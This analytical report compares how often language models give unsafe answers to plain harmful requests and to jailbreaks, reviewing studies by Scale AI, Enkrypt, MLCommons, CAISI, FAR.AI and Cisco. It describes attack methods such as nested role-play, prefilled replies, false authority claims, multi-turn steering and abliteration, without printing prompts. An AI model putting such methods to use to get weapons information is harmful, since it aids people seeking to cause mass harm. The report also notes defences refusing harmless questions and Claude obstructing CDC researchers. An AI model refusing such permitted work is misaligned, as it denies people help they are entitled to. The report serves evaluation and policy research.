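The study compares human jailbreaks with automated ones, but it did not test plain requests for the same 240 things, so it does not show how much the jailbreaks added. In the notation of the first section, it gives a′, the share of requests answered under attack, but not a, the share answered when asked plainly. The 70.4% answered under attack would be a 14-fold increase if Cygnet would have answered 5% of the plain requests, but only a 1.4-fold increase if it would have answered half. The first case is more plausible for openly harmful requests to a model trained to resist them, but finding out would require an experiment that makes the same requests with and without jailbreaks.

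Some of the successful jailbreaks in Scale's study may also have been close to plain questions. Red-teamers labelled each success with the tactic that had mattered most, and one label was "Direct Request", defined as directly asking the model a harmful request. Li and colleagues list it among the tactics that worked on all four defences. Some of these conversations may have included persistence or preparation that a single question lacks, but part of the 70% may consist of answers that an ordinary user would have got by asking, perhaps more than once.

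The defences also refused many harmless questions. In an optional survey, red-teamers complained about these refusals, and one said a defended model lapsed into gibberish while answering a question about what doctors do. Another thought the defences were so strict that users would look for a different product. If a company released such a model, customers would get unusually little from plain questions, which would be part of why the ratio of jailbreak answers to plain answers looked high.

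A company deploying a model would usually want it to refuse fewer ordinary questions than these research defences do, which raises a. It would also add filters on prompts and answers, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out, and those filters could lower a′.

HarmBench's measure of success also leaves out accuracy. Reviewers checked whether an answer was harmful and addressed the whole request, but did not test whether its instructions would work, so the study gives no value for u, the share of answers that are correct.

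### Export-controlled material in the results

Before releasing the data, Scale removed "sensitive and export-controlled information" with the help of lawyers, who checked the remainder against the ITAR and the EAR. Li and colleagues deleted many of the requests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed every model answer from the remaining conversations. Researchers must apply for access to this reduced set and may use it only for non-commercial research.

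The deletions were probably large. The four success rates imply about 685 successful attacks on HarmBench requests, but the released set has 537 conversations. Some of the difference may come from attacks that took only one message.

This removal is the study's only direct link to the Institute's legal question, but it does not prove that jailbreaks extract export-controlled data. The paper does not say how many items the lawyers considered controlled, or under which rule, and a company that publishes a dataset worldwide has good reason to delete anything doubtful. The removal also does not show that a jailbreak was necessary to get the material. At most, it suggests that c, the share of correct answers containing controlled information in the legal sense, may have been above zero for a small model in 2024.

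### Recovering knowledge that a model had "unlearned"

All the defences so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to stop it from coming out. *Machine unlearning* is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself while preserving the model's other abilities. If it worked, a jailbreak would have no dangerous knowledge to extract. Li and colleagues tested this by applying a method called RMU to the same Llama model. Afterwards the model did worse on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity but kept its general knowledge.

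Scale then took 43 questions from a benchmark of dual-use biosecurity knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and rewrote them so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so Scale dropped it, let them choose their questions and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. Staff graded the answers by hand.

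Human red-teamers' success rate at recovering knowledge was 39.6 percentage points above that of the best single automated attack and 25.6 points above that of all six combined. Some of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the model, and the training had only made it harder to reach.

However, the work was much less productive than the attacks on HarmBench requests, with a lower success rate than for any of the four HarmBench defences. A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, so even if the red-teamers had recovered all 43 answers, the successes would account for less than 15 of the 240 hours, with the rest spent on failed attempts.

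Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need experience in the field to recover highly technical knowledge. This seems likely, since a person without training cannot easily rephrase a technical question or notice a wrong answer. But the experiment included no specialists for comparison. The unlearning may also have destroyed some of the knowledge, and a model of this size may never have known some of the answers. Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two success rates because the questions and grading were different.

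If expertise does matter, it matters a great deal for weapons data, because a foreign weapons programme would employ engineers who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. That makes Scale's red-teamers a poor stand-in for the Institute's determined adversary. But those engineers could also ask better plain questions, so their skill would help them extract more information with or without a jailbreak.

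In more recent work, Bengio and colleagues report that developers still find it hard to make unlearning robust. They describe an alternative, filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They report that filtering can prevent users from retraining a model for harmful purposes ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also remove useful abilities from the model. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so it suits virology better than munitions data, which is scattered through ordinary engineering.

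### What later contests and tests found

Scale found that people get past defences that stop automated attacks, and human attackers also succeeded in a separate exercise. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the company Humane Intelligence had about 40 researchers spend two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around safeguards. The government never published the results. Without the number of attempts, we can't tell much about how hard the systems were to break, but the count shows that a small group could find many weaknesses quickly.

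*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, based partly on a human competition against ten models and five defences. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can get past protections that withstand weaker, fixed attacks. Developers who test only against known attacks are therefore likely to overrate their defences.

Layers of defence do slow people down. Bozdemir and colleagues analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which 217 active players tried 11 challenges. About 98% passed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several steps of defence. Players also did better at manipulating what a model said (about 82.5%) than at extracting protected data from it (about 74.6%). But the protected data in such a contest is something the organisers have hidden, so the second figure does not apply to technical knowledge that a model learned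 in training.

Old success rates do not carry over to newer models either. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) re-examined published attacks on web-browsing agents, for which earlier papers had reported success rates as high as 98% on GPT-4o. Reproductions of several headline techniques failed in all 40 trials on newer frontier models. In a separate test with multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 valid attacks. Forty failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and a known technique is an easier test for a model than a person who can invent a new one. These results are a good reason not to apply Scale's 70% to 2026 models, but they do not show that skilled people now fail.

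By most accounts, jailbreaks still succeed but take more work. The falling success rates that Bengio and colleagues describe come from developers' own reports on models released between May 2024 and August 2025, and measure how often indirect attacks succeeded within ten attempts. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stated that human experts and attack algorithms can both consistently get around the safeguards of frontier systems, but that developers' efforts have made this significantly harder. Both can be true because an attacker who fails more often per attempt can still succeed by trying more times. If a developer cuts the chance of success per attempt from 33% to 3.4%, an attacker needs about 20 attempts instead of two for better-than-even odds, but one who keeps trying will usually still succeed.

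The work needed to jailbreak a model also varies widely between products. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests without being rebuilt), whereas the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, says in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". His company sells protection against such attacks, but independent researchers have come to much the same view.

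Some attackers may not need professional skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested frontier models against widely accessible jailbreaks, using requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Multiple models failed to meet its minimal standard. FAR.AI argues that developers have put the most effort into protecting against bioweapons and cyberattacks, so a model with weak protections in those areas probably has weak protections on other subjects.

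## Experiments that ask the same questions plainly and under attack

The Law Reform Institute's case for jailbreaks combines results from two tests that used different models and different questions. Its own testers asked commercial models plain questions about munitions, while Scale AI's red-teamers attacked research defences with requests about crime, misinformation and biological harm. The jailbreaks could explain a higher success rate in the second test, but weaker models or different requests could equally explain it.

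A paired experiment rules out those other explanations. The experimenter gives the same model the same request twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, and judges both answers by the same rules. Only the form of the request changes, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the form. In the notation of the first section, the experiment measures both *a*, the share of requests the model answers when asked plainly, and *a′*, the share it answers under attack. In this section, *controlled information* means what developers withhold, and an *unsafe* answer is one that the judges thought the model should not have given.

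Pairing can also show how many requests succeed with both methods. A jailbreak may unlock some requests and make others fail, for example because the model recognises the attack and refuses, or loses track of the question inside a complicated story. Suppose a model answers 27% of requests plainly and 84% under attack. The jailbreak then unlocked at least 57% of the requests and at most 73%, which is the share that failed when asked plainly. An attacker who tries both methods would get answers to between 84% and 100%. Published studies usually give only the two rates, so readers can work out these ranges but not the exact number of requests that succeed both ways.

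### Enkrypt AI's test of ten commercial models

Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security tools for AI systems, ran a paired test on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, reported in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 200 requests of their own, 50 for each class, split evenly among requests for facts, instructions, new ideas and guidance on synthesis. They added 180 requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark by Scale AI.

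The researchers put each request to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral in three forms. The direct form left the request unchanged. The obfuscated form disguised the text, for instance by encoding it or splitting it up, so that a keyword filter would miss it. The third form placed the request inside several layers of role-play. Two people classified every answer, and an arbitration step settled their disagreements.

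The median model gave unsafe answers to 33.8% of Enkrypt's own 200 requests when they were asked directly, 51.5% when they were obfuscated and 86.0% when they were put in nested role-play. Nested role-play therefore raised the median to about 2.5 times the direct rate, close to the maximum possible increase of 3.0 times, at which every answer would be unsafe. Results for individual models varied much more than the medians suggest.

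| Model | Unsafe answers | Gain from changing the form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% direct, 84% in role-play | 3.1 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% direct, 86% in role-play | 5.1 times |
| Mistral Small | 89% to 96% in every form | at most 1.08 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% to 28%, depending on the form | at most 14 times |

Jailbreaks greatly increased the rate of unsafe answers from GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, but barely changed it for Mistral Small, which refused few plain requests. Claude Opus 4 may have had the largest relative increase of the four, but even its highest rate, 28%, was below the median model's rate for direct requests. Asking Mistral Small plainly produced unsafe answers more often than jailbreaking GPT-4.1 or Llama 4 Maverick, although a smaller model's answers may well be less accurate.

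The rate of unsafe answers also varied more between models than between classes of weapon. Overall, it was 13% for Claude Opus 4 and 94% for Mistral Small, while the medians for the four classes of weapon ranged from 55.1% (nuclear) to 71.3% (chemical).

Kumar and colleagues conclude that most safeguards match superficial patterns rather than detect what the user wants. The jump under role-play fits that explanation, but it could also occur if models detect what the user wants and answer anyway. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a related benchmark, found signs of the second explanation. It examined cases in which a model behaved safely with one version of a prompt and unsafely with another. In roughly a third of the cases with readable reasoning, that reasoning identified the adversarial tactic and the model still complied, so better detection alone would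 not fix those failures.

The Enkrypt study has several weaknesses. Enkrypt sells protection for AI models, so it has an interest in finding that they need it. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, where review is usually lighter than at the main conference. Its bibliography wrongly lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a co-author of FORTRESS and dates the benchmark to 2024, although researchers at Scale AI published it in June 2025. The stated total of 11,400 answers equals 380 requests in three forms on ten models, so it does not include the harmless FORTRESS questions, even though the paper reports results for them. Enkrypt withheld its full set of requests for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot rerun the full test.

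The most important limitation is what counted as "unsafe". Raters did not check whether answers were correct, and they counted an answer as unsafe even if it only repeated or paraphrased harmful content from the prompt, which gives the user nothing new. Kumar and colleagues report that role-play also doubled the success rate on the benign FORTRESS prompts. Some of the increase on dangerous requests may therefore come from the stories that role-play produces and how raters judged them, rather than from information the model would otherwise have withheld.

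These faults make the exact percentages doubtful, but they probably don't explain a difference as large as the one between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small, because the same raters used the same categories for both. The results are from the second quarter of 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

### When the baseline is already an attack

On the FORTRESS requests the gap was much smaller. The median rates were 60.3% for the direct form, 63.5% for the obfuscated form and 81.1% for nested role-play, so role-play raised the median by a factor of only 1.3. The gap was smaller because experts wrote the FORTRESS prompts to get past safeguards, so even the "direct" form already contains an attack. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 of these prompts, each with its own list of yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. Scale AI puts the whole collection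 at more than 1,010 prompts.

The 60.3% is thus the success rate of one jailbreak, and the 81.1% is the rate when that jailbreak is wrapped in another. Neither figure measures how often the models would have answered a plain query. Disguising the text of a FORTRESS prompt made no statistically detectable difference, perhaps because the original wording had already got past whatever the disguise was meant to evade.

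The same doubt applies less strongly to Enkrypt's own 200 requests. The company produced them with an automated method for making red-teaming data and calls the direct versions "unmodified adversarial requests". If some contained a persuasive framing, the true rate for plain queries was probably below 33.8%, and the true gain from jailbreaks was larger than measured.

Lee and colleagues, at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, removed this problem for their own benchmark. Its 1,235 adversarial prompts, 739 of them from FORTRESS, come in English and Korean versions. They stripped out the role-play, obfuscation and emotional appeals, leaving one- or two-sentence requests with the same harmful aim. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied with an average of 9.6% of these direct requests.

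Lee and colleagues describe this as a substantial drop from the adversarial versions, but subtracting one result from the other doesn't give its size because they scored the two sets differently. For direct requests, they counted how often a model complied. For adversarial prompts, they used a score from 0 to 100, in which a refusal earns 0 and any other answer earns the weighted share of harmful details it contains. Because no answer can earn more than 100, a model's score can't exceed the percentage of prompts it answered. The highest-scoring model had 51, so it answered at least 51% of the adversarial prompts, and probably many more. The lowest had 6, which shows only that it answered at least 6%.

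The Korean versions show how closely a jailbreak's advantage can depend on its wording. Translating the adversarial prompts from English lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average. The red-teamers had refined their attacks in repeated trials on American models, and Lee and colleagues suspect that translation undid some of that refinement. Translating direct requests changed the score by less than one point on average, but the effect differed between groups of models. Closed models complied with direct requests 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean. The five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often, even though jailbreaks were less effective on them in Korean.

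One part of the benchmark is fairly close to the Institute's subject. It contains 94 prompts that ask for sensitive military or infrastructure information in the style of an encyclopedia query, because the researchers suspected that models refuse "how-to" requests but disclose the same kind of detail as plain fact. One would expect this pattern if refusals depend on how alarming a request sounds. However, the prompts cover topics such as where units are located and how bases are laid out, and much of that would not be technical data under the ITAR.

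### MLCommons's baseline and under-attack scores

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, has built the paired design into a regular test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, reported the first full results in October 2026. Their main measure is the *resilience gap*:

share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

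The baseline uses rules that the consortium wrote for a separate safety benchmark, AILuminate. This is an advantage over studies that define harm themselves, because researchers who want to show that an attack works could choose a definition that makes it look more effective. An answer counts as unsafe if it treats the harmful act as acceptable, even if it contains no usable information, or if it gives help that someone could act on.

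The test put 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, to eight open-weight models. Each model received every request once in its original form and once in each attacked version, always as a single message. The results include eleven attacks, all drawn from published or submitted work. Across all models and categories, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the attacked versions.

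That is a small fraction of the 52-point rise in Enkrypt's median, and much of the difference comes from what each study averaged. Enkrypt's figure is for one attack that worked well, while the 18.65% is an average over eleven attacks, many of which had little effect. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, but encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the model's instructions and small changes to the text fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, just above the baseline. The average understates what a persistent attacker would get, because they can try several methods and keep the best result.

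The gap also differed between small and large models. It averaged about 21 points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters by the benchmark's classification. Since the mean for all eight was 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Averaged over the eleven attacks, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 each gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

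Maple and colleagues offer three explanations for these negative gaps and cannot yet tell which is right. The model may have misinterpreted the transformed request, the automated judge may have misinterpreted the disguised answer, or the model may have detected the jailbreak and refused because of it. In the third case, the jailbreak would be counterproductive, because the same request might have succeeded if asked plainly.

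Unlike the overall average, the rate of unsafe answers in the "Indiscriminate Weapons" category, which covers weapons of mass destruction, rose nearly fivefold under attack, from 3.65% to 17.85%. Only violent crime, which had the lowest baseline, had a larger gap. The rate for sexual content, which had the highest baseline, fell slightly. This pattern is consistent with the ceiling on gains, since the models seldom gave unsafe answers to plain weapons requests, which left more room for the rate to rise.

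The weapons figure is based on little data, though. Eight models each received 24 plain requests, so the 3.65% rate represents seven of 192 answers. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.8% to 7.3%, which means the true increase could be anywhere from 2.4 to 10 times. That range doesn't account for the same few requests recurring across models. The consortium also withheld the weapons results for individual models, partly because it could not yet calculate reliable margins of error for them.

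The researchers chose requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a preliminary run, and then favoured those that most of the twelve had handled safely. This selection leaves room for an attack to increase unsafe answers, but it also means that 11.08% does not estimate how often plain harmful requests succeed in general.

The automated judge was also unreliable. On 859 answers that people had labelled, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in the full benchmark, it would have reported at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, but the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. It must have raised false alarms far less often on the benchmark, perhaps because many of the answers were simple refusals. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the scores.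 Maple and colleagues add that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests, so some of the gap may come from extra mistakes under attack.

An earlier release, version 0.5 from October 2025, had a gap of 19.8 points. MLCommons set that version's baseline with 1,200 prompts from a public AILuminate set, under the conditions a "naïve, non-adversarial user" would meet. The fall from 19.8 to 7.57 isn't evidence that models became safer, because the consortium changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the releases.

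### Why one correction factor will not do

Many safety tests use only plain queries, which are easy to run and repeat. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* tried 27 models this way, with one question, one answer and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers varied only the user's stated purpose, which was harmful, neutral or benign. They ask readers to treat every figure as a lower bound. If testers knew how far such a score falls below the true exposure, they could multiply it by some standard factor.

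In Enkrypt's results, multiplying a model's rate on plain questions by a single factor doesn't reliably predict its rate under attack. The medians suggest a factor of about 2.5. For GPT-4.1, which had a plain rate of 27%, that gives 69% under attack, but the measured rate was 84%. For Llama 4 Maverick it gives 43%, half the measured 86%. For Mistral Small it gives more than 200%, which is impossible.

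Adding a fixed number of points fails in the same way, since Mistral Small had at most 11 points left to gain. Multiplying the odds of an unsafe answer can never give a result above 100%, but no single multiplier fits all the models. Role-play multiplied the odds by about 14 for GPT-4.1 and 30 for Llama 4 Maverick, while no change of form could have multiplied them by more than about 3 for Mistral Small. The plain scores don't rank the models usefully either. Llama 4 Maverick looked safer than GPT-4.1 when the testers asked directly, but the two were nearly level under role-play.

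Other paired tests found similar differences between models. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers above 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, while the Claude models stayed close to zero. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) put 1,200 hazard prompts to 25 models in prose and in verse. Verse raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 8.08% to 43.07%, and changes for individual models ranged from −1.68 to +67.90 percentage points.

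Testers still find no common factor when they look only at weapons requests. The version 0.5 scores in the following table come from a comparison in Bisconti and colleagues' paper.

| Test, weapons requests only | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, own requests, nested role-play (medians) | 33.8% | 86.0% | 52.2 points | 2.5 |
| MLCommons version 0.5 | 20.10% | 43.62% | 23.5 points | 2.2 |
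| Maple and colleagues, version 1.0 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.2 points | 4.9 |
| Bisconti and colleagues, verse | 6.81% | 45.13% | 38.3 points | 6.6 |

The tests used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the table cannot show which of these caused the variation. It does show that a ratio from one test is a poor guide to another. The ratio varies even for a single model. Unsafe answers from Llama 4 Maverick increased about fivefold under Enkrypt's role-play and more than eightfold when requests were written in verse. Testers therefore can't reliably estimate how a model behaves under attack from its answers to plain questions, and have to test it with attacks.

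A success rate also leaves out the attacker's effort. FAR.AI measured cost instead, and reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks was cheap to get from two of the four models it tested.

On the Institute's question, the paired evidence supports "far more" where a model refuses most plain requests and the attack suits that model. It does not support "far more" for a model like Mistral Small. The evidence also comes from requests about weapons of mass destruction and crime, which developers train models to refuse. A paired test of munitions data would need an export specialist to classify both answers to every question, because counting refusals cannot show whether the attack extracted more controlled detail.

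## Tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and other public chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, a US government centre, the research organisation FAR.AI and two security companies tested well-known AI models, and jailbreaks succeeded on up to 100% of requests. The tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes, so *controlled information* in this section means information that developers withhold. Some testers also measured how often the models answered plain requests, as the paired experiments did, but others published only jailbreak results.

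### The same jailbreak on Chinese and American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

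The ratio of almost twelve to one compares two groups of models under the same attack. It does not measure how much the jailbreak added, because the announcement, like Scale AI's study of red-teamers, gives no rate for the same requests without a jailbreak. The 8% also applies to only one technique, and an attacker who failed with it could try others.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the models' weights themselves instead of using the companies' services. That was possible only for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The 94% therefore applies to the model without any filters that DeepSeek may add to its own service.

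A later test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), included plain requests. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The testers wrote 30 cyberattack requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose. They gave these to each model plainly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Automated graders judged whether each answer fully complied and what percentage of the relevant keywords it contained.

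GLM-5.2 complied with few of the cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its answers. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models, and jailbreaks often reduced the detail in those answers too. The model may have refused more often when jailbroken, or its answers may have become vaguer. Either way, someone looking for details would often have done better by asking plainly. However, keywords are a crude measure of detail, since a wrong answer can contain all of them, and CAISI states that its biology test did not assess accuracy.

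The cyber results also depended on whether the request sounded criminal. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws, so a jailbreak could not have raised its compliance rate on those tasks. These tasks are the closest parallel in these tests to the Law Reform Institute's plain questions about munitions, because the model helped with sensitive technical work that nobody described as an attack.

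CAISI tested the US models as the public uses them, with any filters in place, but ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would. Some of the difference between the US and Chinese models' biology results may therefore come from filters rather than training.

### Models that refuse almost every plain request

FAR.AI researchers Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found a much larger effect from jailbreaks on another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For *Security Stress Test*, they tested it in May 2026 with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

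| Attack | Overall success | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | about 15 minutes | the user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | the user's message and the standing instructions |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | both of these and the start of the reply |

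The ratio of jailbroken to plain answers is undefined because the plain rate was zero. Struppek and colleagues do not report how many requests they used. If 99.6% is a simple share of all requests, there were at least 223, since one failure among fewer would round to a lower figure. Zero answers to 223 plain requests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. On those assumptions, the public jailbreak multiplied the number of answers by more than 70.

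The researchers attribute these results to "low-skill attackers", but they carried out the attacks themselves. The label describes how easy they thought the methods were. It is fair for the public jailbreak, which they reused unchanged. A novice might need longer than 45 or 150 minutes to develop the other two methods, and might not recognise a wrong answer.

The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter or blocked a known attack. The old jailbreak still worked, so this failure did not result from anyone downloading the model.

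Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed the same pattern six months later. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its reply themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

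Moonshot had already cited its models' refusals when responding to another tester. In July 2026 Mindgard, an AI security testing company, found that jailbreaks could make Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings on 12 September. According to Mindgard, Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month.

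Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It also told Mindgard by email that the models had a "high refusal rate" on requests of this kind in its own tests. Both companies could be right, because K3.1 Pro refused 99.7% of direct requests but complied with nearly all of them under attack. A high refusal rate therefore does little to answer Mindgard's findings unless Moonshot's tests included jailbreaks. In its reported reply, Moonshot did not specify whether they did.

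Mindgard's result is harder to assess than FAR.AI's because bdnews24 gives no success rate, number of attempts or plain-query baseline. Its account shows that the two models can fail, but not how often. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that the researchers did not establish whether the information would work.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would also make unprompted recommendations on other "nefarious" topics and become "inventive and creative". If so, a success rate understates what an attacker receives, because it counts only answers to the questions asked. However, unrequested ideas about weapons may be wrong, and inventive answers need more checking than textbook ones.

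### Cisco's five-turn attacks and the 88% figure

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five conversational turns. They gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises the investigation, gives no success rates. According to the article, Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, thinks no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

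*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) put a much-quoted figure of 88% in a headline about biological weapons. The figure apparently comes from a broader study that Cisco published in May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models, and their highest success rate was 88.30%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. That rate covers many kinds of request, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the July story.

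The May study compared attacks made in a single message with attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Model | Success of single-message attacks | Success of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
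| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Both columns measure attacks, so neither provides a baseline for plain questions. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase is the gain from a long attack over a short one. Nova 2 Lite and the two other Amazon models showed the opposite result, which suggests that persistence does not always help. But each model received 2,006 single messages and only about 466 multi-turn attacks, so differences between the requests may explain part of the gap in either direction.

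These rates also don't estimate what users of the finished products would encounter, because Conley and Chang tested the models without a deployed product's content filters and added instructions, and Cisco had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Conley and Chang used the success and failure labels already in Cisco's dataset and did not judge the answers again.

Cisco had run a similar test on open-weight models in November 2025. Multi-turn attacks succeeded from 25.86% of the time against a Google model to 92.78% against a Mistral model, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. The range for closed models overlaps heavily with this one, so keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model resist multi-turn attacks.

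News coverage of the July test mentions that Claude obstructed researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends attributes this to the Journal's reporting, not to Cisco's test. It is still relevant to the comparison because, as with the over-strict defences in Scale AI's study, blocking more plain questions raises the ratio of jailbroken to plain answers even if attackers get nothing extra. The added blocking hinders honest researchers, who are unlikely to use a jailbreak at work.

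### Testers' interests and standards of proof

Cisco and Mindgard both sell to customers who worry about AI security. Cisco ran its November 2025 test with its own product, AI Defense, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by 'multi-turn' prompt attacks* (2025). FAR.AI depends on funding for safety research, and announced in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it had raised over $30 million to work on problems that its own tests had exposed. It had also worked with OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek and Moonshot, to test GPT-5. It still reported that it had fully bypassed the model's real-time safeguards, a weakness that OpenAI mitigated before release.

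CAISI has no product to promote, but its work is politically sensitive. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the DeepSeek evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with resisting public jailbreaks in 2026, which it probably would not have done if its tests were designed to flatter American companies.

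These interests probably affect which results are published more than they affect the numbers. A security company that fails to break a chatbot has little to announce, so published cases are likely to overstate how often such attempts succeed. Results are more persuasive when testers with different motives agree. In both the government test and FAR.AI's test, DeepSeek models complied with more than 90% of malicious requests under attack, though the tests used different models and requests.

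Agreement about compliance does not show whether the answers were dangerous. CAISI relied on automated graders. Struppek and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers as "highly detailed and capable" but do not explain who judged them or by what standard. They also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. That makes useless answers less likely, but those tasks measure general skill, so a specialist would still have to check the harmful answers.

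The Journal reported that hundreds of ordinary users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. According to Digital Trends, specialists in biology and terrorism later read some of the exchanges and judged part of the information to be dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. The specialists' judgment is better evidence of harmful content than a tester's own label. However, the exchanges can't be used to compare jailbreaks with plain questions without knowing how many of those users simply asked.

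### What open weights change

Users who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals without jailbreak prompts, either by training it further or by *abliteration*, which alters the model's parameters to suppress refusals. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with prompts alone, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

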